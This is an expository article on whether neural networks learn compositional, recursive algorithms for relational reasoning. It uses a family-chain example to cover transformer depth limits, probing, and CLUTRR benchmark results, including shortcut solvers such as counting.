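# Whether neural networks learn compositional, recursive algorithms for relational reasoning

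## What it means to solve a relational task by composition

A relational task requires inferring a relation from other relations. Suppose Michael has a son called John, and John has a sister called Elizabeth. Elizabeth must then be Michael's daughter, although neither statement mentions the two of them together. Neural networks, including the large language models behind today's chatbots, often answer questions like this correctly, but it is harder to establish how. A network might work out the intermediate relations and combine them, or it might rely on some feature of the text that happens to go with the right answer. Ordinary tests can't always distinguish these methods, because both give the same answers on familiar problems and different answers only on longer or more unusual ones. Researchers have argued since the 1980s about which of these methods neural networks can use.

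### A family chain and its sub-results

*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) gives a longer example from a standard generator of family stories. Stella is Kenneth's wife, Gregory is Stella's son, Jim is Gregory's son, Adrian is Jim's brother, and Juan is Adrian's brother. The question is how Juan is related to Kenneth, and the answer is that he is Kenneth's grandson.

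Each stated relation in the chain is a *hop*, so this is a five-hop problem. The operation that solves it is *composition of relations*, which derives the relation between A and C from the relations between A and B and between B and C. Kenneth's wife is Stella and Stella's son is Gregory, so Gregory is Kenneth's son. That conclusion is a *sub-result*, the value of one part of the structure, computed on the way to the answer. The table below lists every relation that follows from the story, reading from left to right along the chain, with brackets around those the story states.

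| | Stella | Gregory | Jim | Adrian | Juan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kenneth's | (wife) | son | grandson | grandson | **grandson** |
| Stella's | | (son) | grandson | grandson | grandson |
| Gregory's | | | (son) | son | son |
| Jim's | | | | (brother) | brother |
| Adrian's | | | | | (brother) |

These entries depend on some conventions: a wife's son counts as a son, brothers share both parents, and people with different names are different people. (Without the last one, Jim's brother's brother might be Jim.) No solver needs the whole table. Combining five links takes four compositions, whatever the order, and produces three intermediate results before the answer.

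### Three ways to get to "grandson"

**Step by step.** Start at Kenneth's end, keep hold of one relation, and update it at each new link:

- wife, then son: Gregory is Kenneth's son
- son, then son: Jim is Kenneth's grandson
- grandson, then brother: Adrian is Kenneth's grandson
- grandson, then brother: Juan is Kenneth's grandson

**By neighbouring pairs.** Combine links that sit next to each other, then combine the results:

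- Round one: wife and son make Gregory Kenneth's son; son and brother make Adrian Gregory's son; the last link, Juan as Adrian's brother, waits.
- Round two: son and son make Adrian Kenneth's grandson.
- Round three: grandson and brother make Juan Kenneth's grandson.

This also takes four compositions, but two of them can happen at the same time, which matters for how many layers a network needs.

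A solver can find the answer by counting. The word "son" occurs twice and no word in the story leads up a generation, so Juan is two generations below Kenneth. Since Juan is male, he is Kenneth's grandson. The solver doesn't need to work out how Gregory, Jim or Adrian is related to Kenneth.

The step-by-step and pairing procedures are both *recursive algorithms*. They apply the same step to parts, then to the results of those parts, to whatever depth the input has. This works because composing two relations yields another relation, which can itself be composed. Sixteen kinship words give 256 ordered pairs, and a solver with a table of those pairs can in principle work through a chain of any length. A solver that instead stored whole five-link chains would have just over a million possible strings of words to cover, though many describe no sensible family, and it still could not solve a six-link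 chain.

Combining links in pairs works only if the grouping doesn't change the answer. Kinship words usually meet this condition, but not always. For example, suppose we want to name someone's father's father's son, who is not the father himself. Composing the last two links first gives "father's brother", which means uncle. Composing the first two links first gives "grandfather's son", which could mean father or uncle. A network's internal states aren't limited to English kinship words, so they could preserve the extra detail, but the network would have to learn to do this.

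Counting is a *shortcut*, meaning a rule that gives right answers on the training distribution by using cues or stored cases, without computing the sub-results. Speed alone does not make a rule a shortcut, since pairing is also fast but is exact.

### Layers, hidden states and depth

A neural network computes in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, passes the sums through a simple non-linear function and hands the result to the next layer. The lists of numbers between input and output are the network's *hidden states*. Training sets the weights, usually by back-propagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986) described in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*. This procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights to shrink the difference between the actual output and the desired one. Nobody specifies what the hidden states should represent,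 so researchers have to work that out by studying the network.

A *recurrent network* reads its input one item at a time, using the same weights each time to combine the new item with the hidden state left from the previous ones. This design suits step-by-step work. A *graph network* gives each person in the story a hidden state and adds a connection for each stated relation. In every round, one shared function updates each person's state from the states of their neighbours.

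A *transformer*, the design behind current language models, processes all the words in parallel, with a hidden state at each word position. *Attention* is the mechanism that moves information between positions: each position takes in a weighted mixture of what other positions hold, and the weights depend on the content (in most language models a position can draw only on itself and on earlier ones). A small network then works on each position separately. Every layer adds its output to what was already there, so that the state after layer *l* is

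h<sub>l</sub> = h<sub>l−1</sub> + f<sub>l</sub>(h<sub>l−1</sub>)

where f<sub>l</sub> is whatever layer *l* computes. The hidden state is therefore a running sum, and a sub-result that one layer writes into it can still be there for a much later layer to use. The number of layers is the network's *depth*, and the designers fix it before training. In *single-pass reasoning*, where the model answers without writing any intermediate steps, all the composition has to happen inside one run through those layers.

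### How the three solutions come apart

As chains get longer, a network that does one composition per layer runs out of layers sooner than one that combines links in pairs, because pairing doubles the stretch of chain covered at each layer. A network that only counts how often each relation appears can't distinguish Kenneth's son's brother, who is his son, from Kenneth's brother's son, who is his nephew, so it must get one of them wrong. But if the training stories always put the parent–child links before the sibling links, as the Juan story does, counting gives the right answer on those stories and on longer chains of the same pattern, so testing on longer chains alone doesn't reveal that the network is counting.

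Changing one link does. Let Gregory be Stella's brother and leave every other sentence alone. Juan is now Kenneth's nephew by marriage.

| | Original story | Gregory as Stella's brother |
|---|---|---|
| Step by step | son, grandson, grandson, grandson | brother-in-law, nephew, nephew, nephew |
| Neighbouring pairs | son, son, grandson, grandson | brother-in-law, son, nephew, nephew |
| Counting "son" | two, so grandson | one, so son |

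The two exact methods reach the same new answer through different sub-results. With pairing, the second value does not change, because Adrian is Gregory's son however Gregory is related to Stella. With the step-by-step method, every sub-result from the altered link onwards changes.

That difference ought to be visible with a *probe*, a small model trained to predict a chosen variable from a network's hidden states. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) worked out what probes should find in a closely related problem, where a transformer must compute the order of some objects after a series of shuffles. If it composes the shuffles one per layer, the share of results that a probe can read off grows linearly with depth. If it pairs neighbours, the share grows exponentially, because each layer doubles the number of shuffles that a position has combined. In their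 version of pairing, every position does this at once, looking back over the last two items, then four, then eight. If a network used this method on the family story, the position for the last link would hold "brother" (Juan to Jim), then "grandson" (Juan to Stella), then "grandson" (Juan to Kenneth).

Li and colleagues also found that some of their networks used both a cue and composition. These networks first determined whether the series of shuffles amounted to an odd or an even number of swaps, which is easy to compute and rules out half of the possible final orders. They then used pairing to choose among the rest.

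A probe can recover intermediate relations even from a network that doesn't work step by step. When every position pairs at once, the position for the third link ends up holding Jim's relation to Kenneth, as it would in a step-by-step network, but the answer about Juan doesn't depend on it. A counter's running tally over the story is none, one, two, two, two, from which a probe could reconstruct "wife, son, grandson, grandson, grandson" even though the network never composed anything. To test whether a value affects the answer, researchers replace part of the hidden state on one input with its value on another input and observe the output, a method known as an *interchange intervention* or activation patching. If "nephew" replaces "grandson" for Jim, the final answer should change in a step-by-step network and stay the same in one that pairs.

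### Generalising, computing sub-results, reusing a step

A report that a network "reasons compositionally" may rest on any of three claims, which people often conflate but which each need their own evidence. The claims are that the network *generalises* (it is accurate on cases left out of training), that it *computes sub-results*, and that it *reuses one step recursively*.

Kinds of generalisation differ in what training leaves out. Cases that training systematically omitted are *out-of-distribution*. They might involve new names, new pairings of relations, or chains longer than any in training; accuracy on longer chains is called *length generalisation*. Geiger, Carstensen and colleagues (2020), in *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks*, set a strict standard by allowing no test item to occur anywhere in training. Their networks met it on the task of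 judging whether two items are the same. This answered earlier claims that such networks could not do the task, but judging sameness involves a single relation and no sub-results, so success is not evidence either way about whether networks compute sub-results.

A solver may pass a task that seems to require a relational judgement without making one. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (Vegner, de Souza and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from animal psychology. Experimenters showed animals a pair of items and had them pick another pair with the same relation, either alike or different. Some animals passed, and psychologists took this as evidence that they understood same and different, until later experiments showed that certain animals were responding to how varied the display was.

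In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) gave language models two-hop questions, such as the birth year of a film's director. The director is the *bridge entity*, the intermediate item that links the two facts. They looked for it with the *logit lens*, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate hidden state as if it were the final one. When a Llama 3 model with three billion parameters correctly gave the Spanish for a word's opposite, the English opposite was clearly readable partway through, but when it correctly gave a director's birth year, the director was not. Across tasks, accuracy was only weakly related to whether the intermediate item showed up. A missing trace is weaker evidence than a present one, because the model might hold the item in a form that the logit lens misses, though a second decoding method gave similar results.

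A network that computes the sub-results may still have no general composition step. A transformer applies the same weights at every word position within a layer, but different layers have different weights. It could therefore learn four separate composition tables, each in a higher layer than the last, like a programmer who writes the same line four times instead of writing a loop. It would compute every sub-result correctly on five-link chains but fail at the sixth link. It might also fail on short chains if a pair of relations appeared near the end of a story but had appeared only at the start in training. Recurrent and graph networks reuse their weights by design, so they avoid this problem, but the function they reuse may not be composition.

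Results from the same Llama model give some reason to take the worry seriously. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that, of the questions for which the model got each individual hop right, it failed to combine the hops on 20% to 100%, depending on the task. This is hard to reconcile with a lookup step that the model can freely apply to its own intermediate results.

A network can also fail on a relational task while running the intended compositional procedure. If each composition step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, the network will be right on about 81% of five-link chains and 63% of ten-link chains. Vegner and colleagues point out that a network may hold well-structured representations and still be unable to use them, for instance because a later component interferes before the output.

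### Where the question came from

In an early study of relational learning, *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a small layered network on two family trees of the same shape, one English and one Italian. The trees contained 104 facts, such as who Colin's aunts are. The network learned 100 of them and was tested on the other four in two separate runs, answering all four correctly in the first and three in the second. Although its inputs were arbitrary labels, one of the six hidden units that encoded a person came to represent the person's generation, and another the branch of the family. This shows that training can produce useful hidden features, but it doesn't show that the network composed relations. The network answered only single-relation questions, and it could narrow down Colin's aunts through features like generation and branch without representing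 either of his parents. The test was also very small, with eight held-out answers across the two runs.

Two years later, Fodor and Pylyshyn made the classic objection in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They argued that thought is *systematic*, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They explained this by saying that both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. In "connectionist" networks, as they understood them, each thought has its own node or pattern with no such parts, so nothing in the design explains why the two abilities go together. They extended the argument to inference. If turtles are slower than rabbits and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris, but only if "slower than" is strictly the same relation in both premises. They also thought that nothing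 in a network's architecture rules out a mind that can draw a conclusion from premises with one, three or five parts but not from premises with two, four or six. This last objection is very close to the question of whether a network reuses one step.

Fodor and Pylyshyn did not deny that a network could be wired up to run a symbolic procedure. Their argument was about what explains the ability, and it is still disputed. In *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026) imagine a language with four sentences, which a speaker could store as a plain list. The speaker would behave perfectly, but the list would not explain why all four sentences are on it. They also re-examined a network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni presented in 2023 as an answer to the 1988 challenge. They found that it struggled with rules only slightly outside its training distribution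 and behaved unsystematically on many problems within that distribution.

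## What a network of fixed depth can compute in principle

Suppose a story links nine people in a chain of eight relations. The step-by-step method performs seven compositions, one after another. Composing neighbouring relations in pairs also takes seven compositions, but four can happen at once, then two, then one, so it takes three rounds. A chain of *n* relations takes *n* − 1 compositions with either method, done in *n* − 1 steps along the chain or in log<sub>2</sub> *n* rounds, rounded up, in pairs. For a thousand relations, that is 999 steps or ten rounds.

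Pairing requires composition to be *associative*, meaning that grouping doesn't change the answer. Needing fewer rounds matters for a transformer because its depth is fixed. If each layer could do one round, a 32-layer network could combine at most 33 relations by working along the chain, but 2<sup>32</sup>, or about four billion, by working in pairs. Known constructions need several layers per round, and some need much more width.

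### Exact answers from few layers

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, worked out how a shallow network can reproduce a long step-by-step procedure. They studied *semiautomata*, which have a finite set of states and a rule δ that gives the next state from the current state and the next input symbol:

q<sub>t</sub> = δ(q<sub>t−1</sub>, σ<sub>t</sub>)

Following a family chain fits this pattern if the number of possible relations is limited. The state is how Kenneth is related to the person reached so far, and the input symbol is the next link. A recurrent network can apply δ once per link, but a transformer with fewer layers than links can't.

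The network can instead compose the changes that the links make to the relation. Each link defines a function that maps every possible relation to a new one. The link "son" turns "wife" into "son", "son" into "grandson" and "brother" into "nephew". A layer can combine two such functions without knowing which relation the chain has reached before them. For instance, "son" followed by "brother" makes the same changes as "son" alone. After about log<sub>2</sub> *T* rounds, one function covers all *T* links in the chain, and the network applies it to the starting state to get the answer. Composing functions is always associative, so the method works even where English kinship words are ambiguous, as long as each state holds enough detail to determine the next one. Liu and colleagues proved that a transformer can do this for every semiautomaton, with depth that grows as log *T* and width that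 depends on the number of states but not on *T*.

Some procedures need fewer layers still. For a light switch whose inputs are "toggle" and "do nothing", a single attention layer can average over all the inputs to find the number of toggles, and the small network that follows it can check whether that number is odd. Liu and colleagues used Krohn and Rhodes's 1965 algebraic theorem to extend this idea to every *solvable* semiautomaton, roughly one that breaks down into memory cells and counters that wrap round like a clock. The depth then depends on the number of states but not on the length of the input. For a piece that moves left and right along a row of squares with a wall at each end, two layers are enough however long the row is.

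Liu and colleagues call all these solutions "shortcuts", but they mean only that the depth grows more slowly than *T*. *Shallow solution* is a clearer name, because the networks give the right state at every position for every input of length *T*, whereas a solver that counts the word "son" goes wrong as soon as the order of the links matters. The definition also admits a network that stores the answer to every possible input, but that network would have to be enormously wide, so they concentrated on solutions whose width grows at most polynomially with *T*. Memorisation can't explain their training results either, because their networks were trained on at most a million sequences of 100 symbols, and even two symbols allow about 10<sup>30</sup> such sequences.

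The proofs give a separate network for each *T*, so they promise exact answers up to a chosen length and nothing beyond it.

### Why five objects are harder than four

A constant number of layers is probably not enough, in general, to solve a game in which someone lines up five balls, swaps them two at a time, and asks where the fifth ball ends up. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) uses the game to show that tracking a changing situation can require composing permutations of five objects.

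The argument that this is too hard for a fixed number of layers depends on the circuit class TC<sup>0</sup>. This class contains the problems that circuits of logic gates can solve with a fixed number of layers, however long the input, and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. The circuits may use threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) describes these problems as ones that enough processors could solve in parallel in constant time. It proves that fixed-depth transformers can solve only problems in TC<sup>0</sup>, assuming that the number of bits in each internal number grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length, which is enough to tell positions in the text apart. *Transformers in Uniform TC<sup>0</sup>* (2024) extends the result to far higher precision than anyone would use in practice.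 According to *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results still place transformers that write no intermediate steps inside this class.

Composing permutations of five objects is *complete* for the class NC<sup>1</sup>, which consists of problems solvable by circuits with two-input gates whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. As Li and colleagues explain, this means that any other state-tracking task in the class can be converted into this one. If a fixed-depth transformer could compose these permutations for inputs of every length, TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> would be the same class. Complexity theorists generally expect the two to differ, but nobody has proved it.

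The number five comes from algebra. The permutations of four objects break down into a stack of counters that wrap around, so the constant-depth method of Liu and colleagues covers them. The 60 permutations of five objects that are made up of an even number of swaps don't break down this way.

Many relational tasks are much easier than this. "Taller than" composed with "taller than" is always "taller than", so only the two ends of a chain of such statements need to be tracked. The depth a task needs depends on its table of compositions as well as on the length of the chain.

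### A little more depth

Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, showed that a network can carry out any finite-state procedure, including the five-ball game, if its depth grows with the logarithm of the input length *n*. Their network repeats one block of eight layers about log<sub>2</sub> *n* times and then runs nine final layers. Unlike the construction of Liu and colleagues, it uses the same weights for inputs of every length. If the layers don't have to share weights, 4⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ + 5 of them are enough, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, so 32 layers can handle 64 symbols and 80 layers can handle about 262,000. (The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000 because it doesn't round up the logarithm.) The proof assumes idealised attention, which divides its weight equally among the best-matching positions, and layers that can select which parts of the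 hidden state to read.

The result also applies to relations. If *b* layers can perform some associative operation on two items, a number of layers proportional to *b* log *n* can combine *n* items.

Merrill and Sabharwal also considered whether a chain of links of any length connects two members of a group. Their network finds which pairs are joined by a path of one link, then up to two, four, eight and so on. To double the reach, it looks for a person *k* such that short enough paths run from *i* to *k* and from *k* to *j*. A group of *n* people takes 18 + 2⌈log<sub>2</sub> *n*⌉ layers, so 32 layers are enough for 128 people. But the network must check every possible *k* for every pair, and each check gets its own blank position in the input. For 128 people, that is more than two million positions. Width can't replace depth here, because a fixed-depth transformer stays inside TC<sup>0</sup>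 even if its width grows polynomially with the input.

Following a chain of lookups also takes logarithmic depth. In *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) used strings of letters in which one hop means finding the last earlier occurrence of the current letter and moving to the letter after it. In "baebcabebdea", the "a" before the final one is at position 6 and is followed by "b", so the one-hop answer is "b". The "b" before that one is at position 4 and is followed by "c", so the two-hop answer is "c".

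A transformer can answer a *k*-hop question with ⌊log<sub>2</sub> *k*⌋ + 2 layers, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. Once every position stores a pointer to the place one hop away, each position can copy the pointer stored at that place, which leads two hops away. Repeating this step doubles the distance to four hops, and so on. Six layers are therefore enough for sixteen hops. Sanford and colleagues also showed that transformers of limited width can't do much better if a standard conjecture about parallel computers is true. The conjecture is that machines with limited memory need a number of rounds of communication proportional to log *N* to tell one ring of *N* nodes from two rings half that size.

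A recurrent network can easily follow a chain whose links arrive in order, but it is badly suited to this task because the hops run backwards through the text, which it processes only once, from left to right. Sanford and colleagues proved that for this task it needs either *k* layers or a hidden state whose size grows at least as fast as *N*/*k*<sup>6</sup>, where *N* is the length of the string.

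### When one lookup has to wait for another

A single layer can fail at even one composition. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, 2024) gives the example of a prompt that lists the mothers of *n* people and the professions of *n* people, then asks for the profession of John's mother. In a one-layer network, the position that holds "John" selects what to retrieve before it receives the information that his mother is Helen, so it would have to retrieve everyone's profession to guarantee a correct answer.

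Describing an arbitrary table with *n* entries and *n* possible values takes *n* log<sub>2</sub> *n* bits. A layer with *H* attention heads, each of which passes on *d* numbers of *p* bits, can carry at most *H*(*d* + 1)*p* bits from the table (the extra number is the total used to normalise the attention weights). If the table needs more bits, the layer must get some questions wrong. For example, 12 heads that each pass on 64 numbers of 16 bits can carry 12,480 bits, which is enough for a table of about 1,200 people. For twice as many people, the theorem gives an error rate of at least 18%, averaged over random tables and questions.

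This result is less about composition than it first appears. Peng and colleagues point out that the same argument applies to a list of birthplaces followed by "where was Einstein born?" if the model must answer at the last word, because that position does not yet contain Einstein's name. They also say that the bound no longer holds with more than one layer. If each fact is already stored at a single position, one layer can retrieve "Helen" and the next can look up her profession.

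Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, designed a harder task that is difficult even for networks with several layers. The network has to apply *L* functions in turn, and most of the steps also depend on part of the question. Because the question comes at the end of the text and attention in most language models brings in only earlier text, the positions that hold the functions never receive the question and can't combine the functions in advance. A small network with *L* + 1 layers can do the task, but one with *L* layers needs a width that grows as a power of the prompt length. If every position can attend to both earlier and later text, the network can combine the functions in pairs, and a number of layers proportional to log *L* is enough.

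Chen and colleagues proved this without assuming any unproven conjecture, which nobody had done before for more than one layer. The result is extremely weak as a practical limit, though. For a prompt of *n* words or word-pieces, it rules out *L*-layer networks only when *Hdp* is at most *n* raised to the power 2<sup>−4*L*</sup>. With two layers the exponent is 1/256, so even a trillion-word prompt gives a threshold of about 1.1, far below the *Hdp* of every real network.

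### Writing the steps out

A language model can also work around its limited depth by writing down intermediate results, which is called *chain of thought*. Whatever it writes becomes part of its input, so each new word gets another pass through all the layers. For the story about Juan and Kenneth, it could write down each intermediate relation, so a longer chain of relations would take more writing but no more layers.

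In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how the number of written steps affects what a transformer can compute. If the number of steps grows in proportion to the length of the input, a transformer can carry out any finite-state procedure, so it can track the five balls through any number of swaps. If the number of steps can grow polynomially, transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time. These constructions again assume idealised attention and slightly modified layers.

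A logarithmic number of written steps adds very little computational power. The 2023 paper showed that transformers with this many steps can solve only problems that a computer can solve with logarithmic memory, and a later result, which Merrill and Sabharwal restate in their 2025 paper, shows that they remain in TC<sup>0</sup>. A logarithmic number of extra layers is much more useful because each layer updates every position at once, while a written step adds only one word or word-piece to the text.

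### Which structures are easier to learn

All of these results concern what a network could do with the right weights. *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2019) tries to explain why some designs learn reasoning tasks from fewer examples than others, even when all of them can represent the solution. It attributes the difference to *algorithmic alignment*, the degree to which a network's modules match the steps of an algorithm for the task.

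Finding the shortest route on a map is one example. The Bellman–Ford algorithm keeps a distance estimate for every place. In each round, it updates a place's estimate by adding each neighbour's distance to the length of the connecting road and keeping the smallest total. A graph network already passes information between objects in rounds, so its module only has to learn this update. A plain layered network that receives the whole map as one long input has to learn the entire loop.

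Xu and colleagues made this precise by supposing that a network has *n* modules and that an algorithm assigns each module *i* a function *f<sub>i</sub>* to learn. If C(*f<sub>i</sub>*) is the number of examples needed to learn that function to a chosen accuracy, the network aligns with the task at the value *M* when

*n* · max<sub>*i*</sub> C(*f<sub>i</sub>*) ≤ *M*

A small *M* means good alignment. Under their assumptions, *M* examples are enough to learn the whole task to a similar accuracy. By this reasoning, a module that performs a single composition should be comparatively easy to train, because it only has to learn pairs of relations, not whole chains.

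The theorem assumes that the modules train one after another, with the correct intermediate values as their targets. This assumption matters a great deal for relational tasks, where the open question is usually whether a network will discover those values from final answers alone. Xu and colleagues did find the same pattern in experiments without these targets, where only graph networks with enough rounds generalised on tasks like shortest paths.

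### What training finds

A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. Sanford and colleagues tested whether it does by training transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters, with questions of up to sixteen hops. Four layers were enough for four hops, five for eight and six for sixteen, as their formula predicts.

Liu and colleagues trained networks on 19 semiautomata, including permutations of five objects. For each one, the best of 20 runs got above 99% accuracy on new sequences of the training length, but training was unstable, and accuracy sometimes fell as training continued. The networks that learned the light-switch task were also less accurate when toggles were rarer or more common than in training, and when sequences were longer. One would expect this from a network that counts the toggles but has never learned whether certain totals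 are odd or even. A shallow solution that training has only partly found can therefore fail in the same way as a shortcut.

In their 2025 paper, Merrill and Sabharwal trained transformers with 6 to 24 layers to compose even permutations of five objects, and measured how far into a sequence the best network of each depth stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that distance took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in their construction. By their fitted line, a 24-layer network reaches roughly 310 permutations, while the construction's formula guarantees only 16. Accuracy of 95% is an easier standard than exactness, but the gap is large enough that the constants in these proofs are a poor guide to what trained networks can do.

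There is much less theory about why training succeeds. Sanford and colleagues called this an open question in 2024, and *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies it for training data that range from easy to hard.

The impossibility results also don't rule out practical success. If TC<sup>0</sup> and NC<sup>1</sup> differ, every fixed-depth transformer must eventually fail on some sequence of swaps, but the theory doesn't give the length at which this happens or how often the network will fail there. Peng and colleagues similarly qualify their own bounds, noting that people routinely solve very large instances of some problems that are intractable in the worst case. They also found that language models made mistakes on small composition problems, though they describe that evidence as anecdotal. For chains of five or ten links, the known constructions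 need fewer layers than many current language models have. A shortage of layers is therefore unlikely to explain why such a model fails on a six-link chain, unless training has given it a method that uses layers inefficiently.

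## Tests on longer and unseen combinations, and the shortcuts that pass them

The obvious test of whether a network composes relations is to train it on short chains and evaluate it on longer ones. The results can be hard to interpret because some cues work on both short and long chains, and a network that composes relations can still fail for other reasons.

### How CLUTRR works

*CLUTRR* (Sinha, Sodhani and colleagues, 2019) has become the most popular test of this kind. It is a program that writes short stories about invented families, each with a question about how two of the characters are related. The program generates a random family and fills in the remaining relations with 16 rules, such as "a child's child is a grandchild". It then picks a relation to ask about and replaces it with a chain of relations that imply it. For example, it might replace "grandson" with "son" and "son",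 then replace the second "son" with "son" and "brother", which makes a chain of three links. Further replacements can make the chain any length.

Sinha and colleagues paid online workers to write 6,016 short texts, each describing a chain of one to three links. The program joins these texts into longer stories and draws names at random from a list of 300, so that a name carries no information about the answer. The network chooses its answer from a fixed list of relations.

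The training set leaves out a fifth of the texts, a tenth of the possible chains of three or more links, and every chain above a chosen length. It keeps all the two-link chains, because a network can't learn how two relations combine if that pair never appears in training. In the main experiments, networks trained on chains of either two and three links or two to four, with 5,000 stories of each length, and were tested on chains of two to ten links.

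The accuracy of every 2019 model fell steadily as the chains got longer, and the models that worked from text did badly even on short chains. The best text model scored 67% on stories of two and three links. It combined BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018, with a small recurrent network. A graph network that received the facts directly instead of as text scored 100% on the same stories.

Much of the text models' difficulty came from the wording of the stories. When Sinha and colleagues used the same texts in training and testing but still withheld some combinations of relations, the text models did about as well as the graph network. People also struggled with longer stories when their time was limited. Online workers got 85% of two-link stories right but only 41% of six-link stories, while trained annotators with unlimited time got them all right.

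Sinha and colleagues also added facts that the answer didn't depend on. These wouldn't help a solver that only composed the necessary links, yet most of the text models improved. A recurrent network with attention went from 58% to 70% when the story included irrelevant facts about one of the two people in the question. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the extra sentences revealed people's genders. The graph network's accuracy instead fell from 100% to 24% when the extra facts created a second, longer route between people on the chain. The method it had used to score perfectly on unseen combinations depended on there being only one route.

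### What later models achieve

*Systematic Relational Reasoning With Epistemic Graph Neural Networks* (Khalid and Schockaert, 2024) compared later models, all trained on chains of two to four links. Some of the scores come from earlier papers, so small differences between models mean little.

| Model | Type | 5 links | 10 links |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | graph network | 94% | 41% |
| GAT | graph network with attention | 99% | 68% |
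| LSTM | recurrent network | 98% | 78% |
| Edge transformer | transformer adapted to relations | 99% | 92% |
| NCRL | rule learner | 100% | 97% |
| R5 | rule learner | 99% | 98% |
| EpiGNN | graph network with a built-in composition step | 99% | 98% |

These models score about the same on five-link chains but differ on ten-link chains. The best ones have essentially solved the symbolic version of CLUTRR, in which the model receives relations instead of prose. However, R5 and NCRL work by choosing a path between two people and repeatedly replacing two neighbouring relations with one. Das, Peñaloza and colleagues (2025), in *When No Paths Lead to Rome*, object that designers have hard-wired this path-based approach into several recent models. The scores of R5 and NCRL show that a system given this procedure can learn from short chains which relation replaces each pair. They don't show that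 an ordinary network would discover the procedure.

A conventional program can do the task if it is also given the rules. *Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) treated the chain as a sentence and CLUTRR's rules as its grammar, and used a standard parsing algorithm to reduce the chain to a single relation. When the parser produced an answer, it was right more than 95% of the time. Language models with no training on the task do much worse when they must answer immediately. Seven open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters scored about 53% on chains of two to eight links, even with all the facts listed in the prompt.

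### Generation, gender and the last word

A solver that never composes anything might be able to answer at least half of these questions. The 18 possible answers in CLUTRR's standard test files are nine relations, each with a male and a female form. As in the counting solution for Juan, the solver can add up the moves between generations to find the last person's generation relative to the first person's, then get the last person's gender from the last relation word.

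If the moves cancel out, the answer must be "brother" or "sister", because the files contain no other relation within a generation. Two generations down is always a grandchild, and two up is always a grandparent. One generation down could be a child, a niece or nephew, or a child-in-law, and one generation up has three similar possibilities. If all 18 answers were equally common, a solver that guesses among the three would get (6 + 12/3)/18 of the questions right, or about 56%, regardless of the length of the chain.

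This figure is close to the 53% that Jwa and colleagues measured. The two figures come from different mixes of answers, so the comparison doesn't show that the language models used this cue. But a score at this level isn't evidence of composition.

### Family chains as rows in a table

Cagiano, Molfetta and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-to-Table Interfaces Control Relational Generalisation*, measured how well models can perform using such cues. They turned each family chain into a row of numbers and gave the rows to general-purpose prediction models with no built-in composition step. Each model received 80 labelled examples per answer, all with two or three links, and had to classify chains of four to ten links.

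The three encodings keep different information about a chain. The table shows what each one records about the story of Kenneth and Juan, whose links are wife, son, son, brother and brother. Logistic regression adds up a weighted score for each answer, CatBoost combines many small decision trees, and TabPFN-3 is a network pretrained to make predictions from small tables of data.

| Encoding | What it keeps | Logistic regression | CatBoost | TabPFN-3 |
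|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relation counts | one "wife", two "son", two "brother"; five links | 43% | 27% | 29% |
| Adjacent pairs | wife–son, son–son, son–brother, brother–brother; five links | 41% | 29% | 16% |
| Positions | first "wife", second "son", third "son", and so on; five links | 16% | 11% | 10% |

Guessing at random among the 18 answers would score under 6%. Logistic regression got 43% without information about the order of the links, so a score of 43% on long chains doesn't show that a network uses the order.

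Order does matter for some chains. Cagiano and colleagues calculated that a predictor using only the counts could get at most 71% right among test chains that share their counts with at least one other test chain. They also report a ceiling of 93% for all the test chains, but most of those chains have counts that no other chain shares, so the calculation automatically scores them as correct.

The position encoding keeps the whole chain but did worst. Models using it fitted the short examples with about 99% accuracy, but the columns for the fourth link onwards were always empty in those examples, so the models never learned to use them. When Cagiano and colleagues added the position columns to the counts and then blanked every position after the third, accuracy didn't change. The models were in effect answering from the first three links. This shortcut happens to give the right answer for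 Juan, because Kenneth's wife's son's son is also his grandson.

Training on slightly longer chains didn't fix this. When Cagiano and colleagues added 20 four-link examples per answer instead of 20 more short ones, accuracy on four-link chains rose by 37 to 76 percentage points, depending on the model, but accuracy on chains of five to ten links rose by at most 3 points. Testing only four-link chains would have made this look like a large improvement in generalisation.

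A small recurrent network did much better, with 71% accuracy overall at the largest training size, so short chains contain enough information for far better answers than the table models gave. Its accuracy fell from 90% on four links to 53% on ten. If each composition had the same independent chance of error, 90% after three compositions would mean about 72% after nine. The actual drop is steeper, so the composition step, if there is one, seems to become less reliable as the chain goes on.

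### What the octagon control adds

Counts might work on family chains only because the order of relations often matters little in kinship. Cagiano and colleagues checked this with the *dihedral group* of a regular octagon, the 16 rotations and reflections that leave the shape looking the same. The task is to name the single move that has the same effect as a sequence of moves. Order matters here because turning the octagon and then flipping it generally gives a different result from flipping it first.

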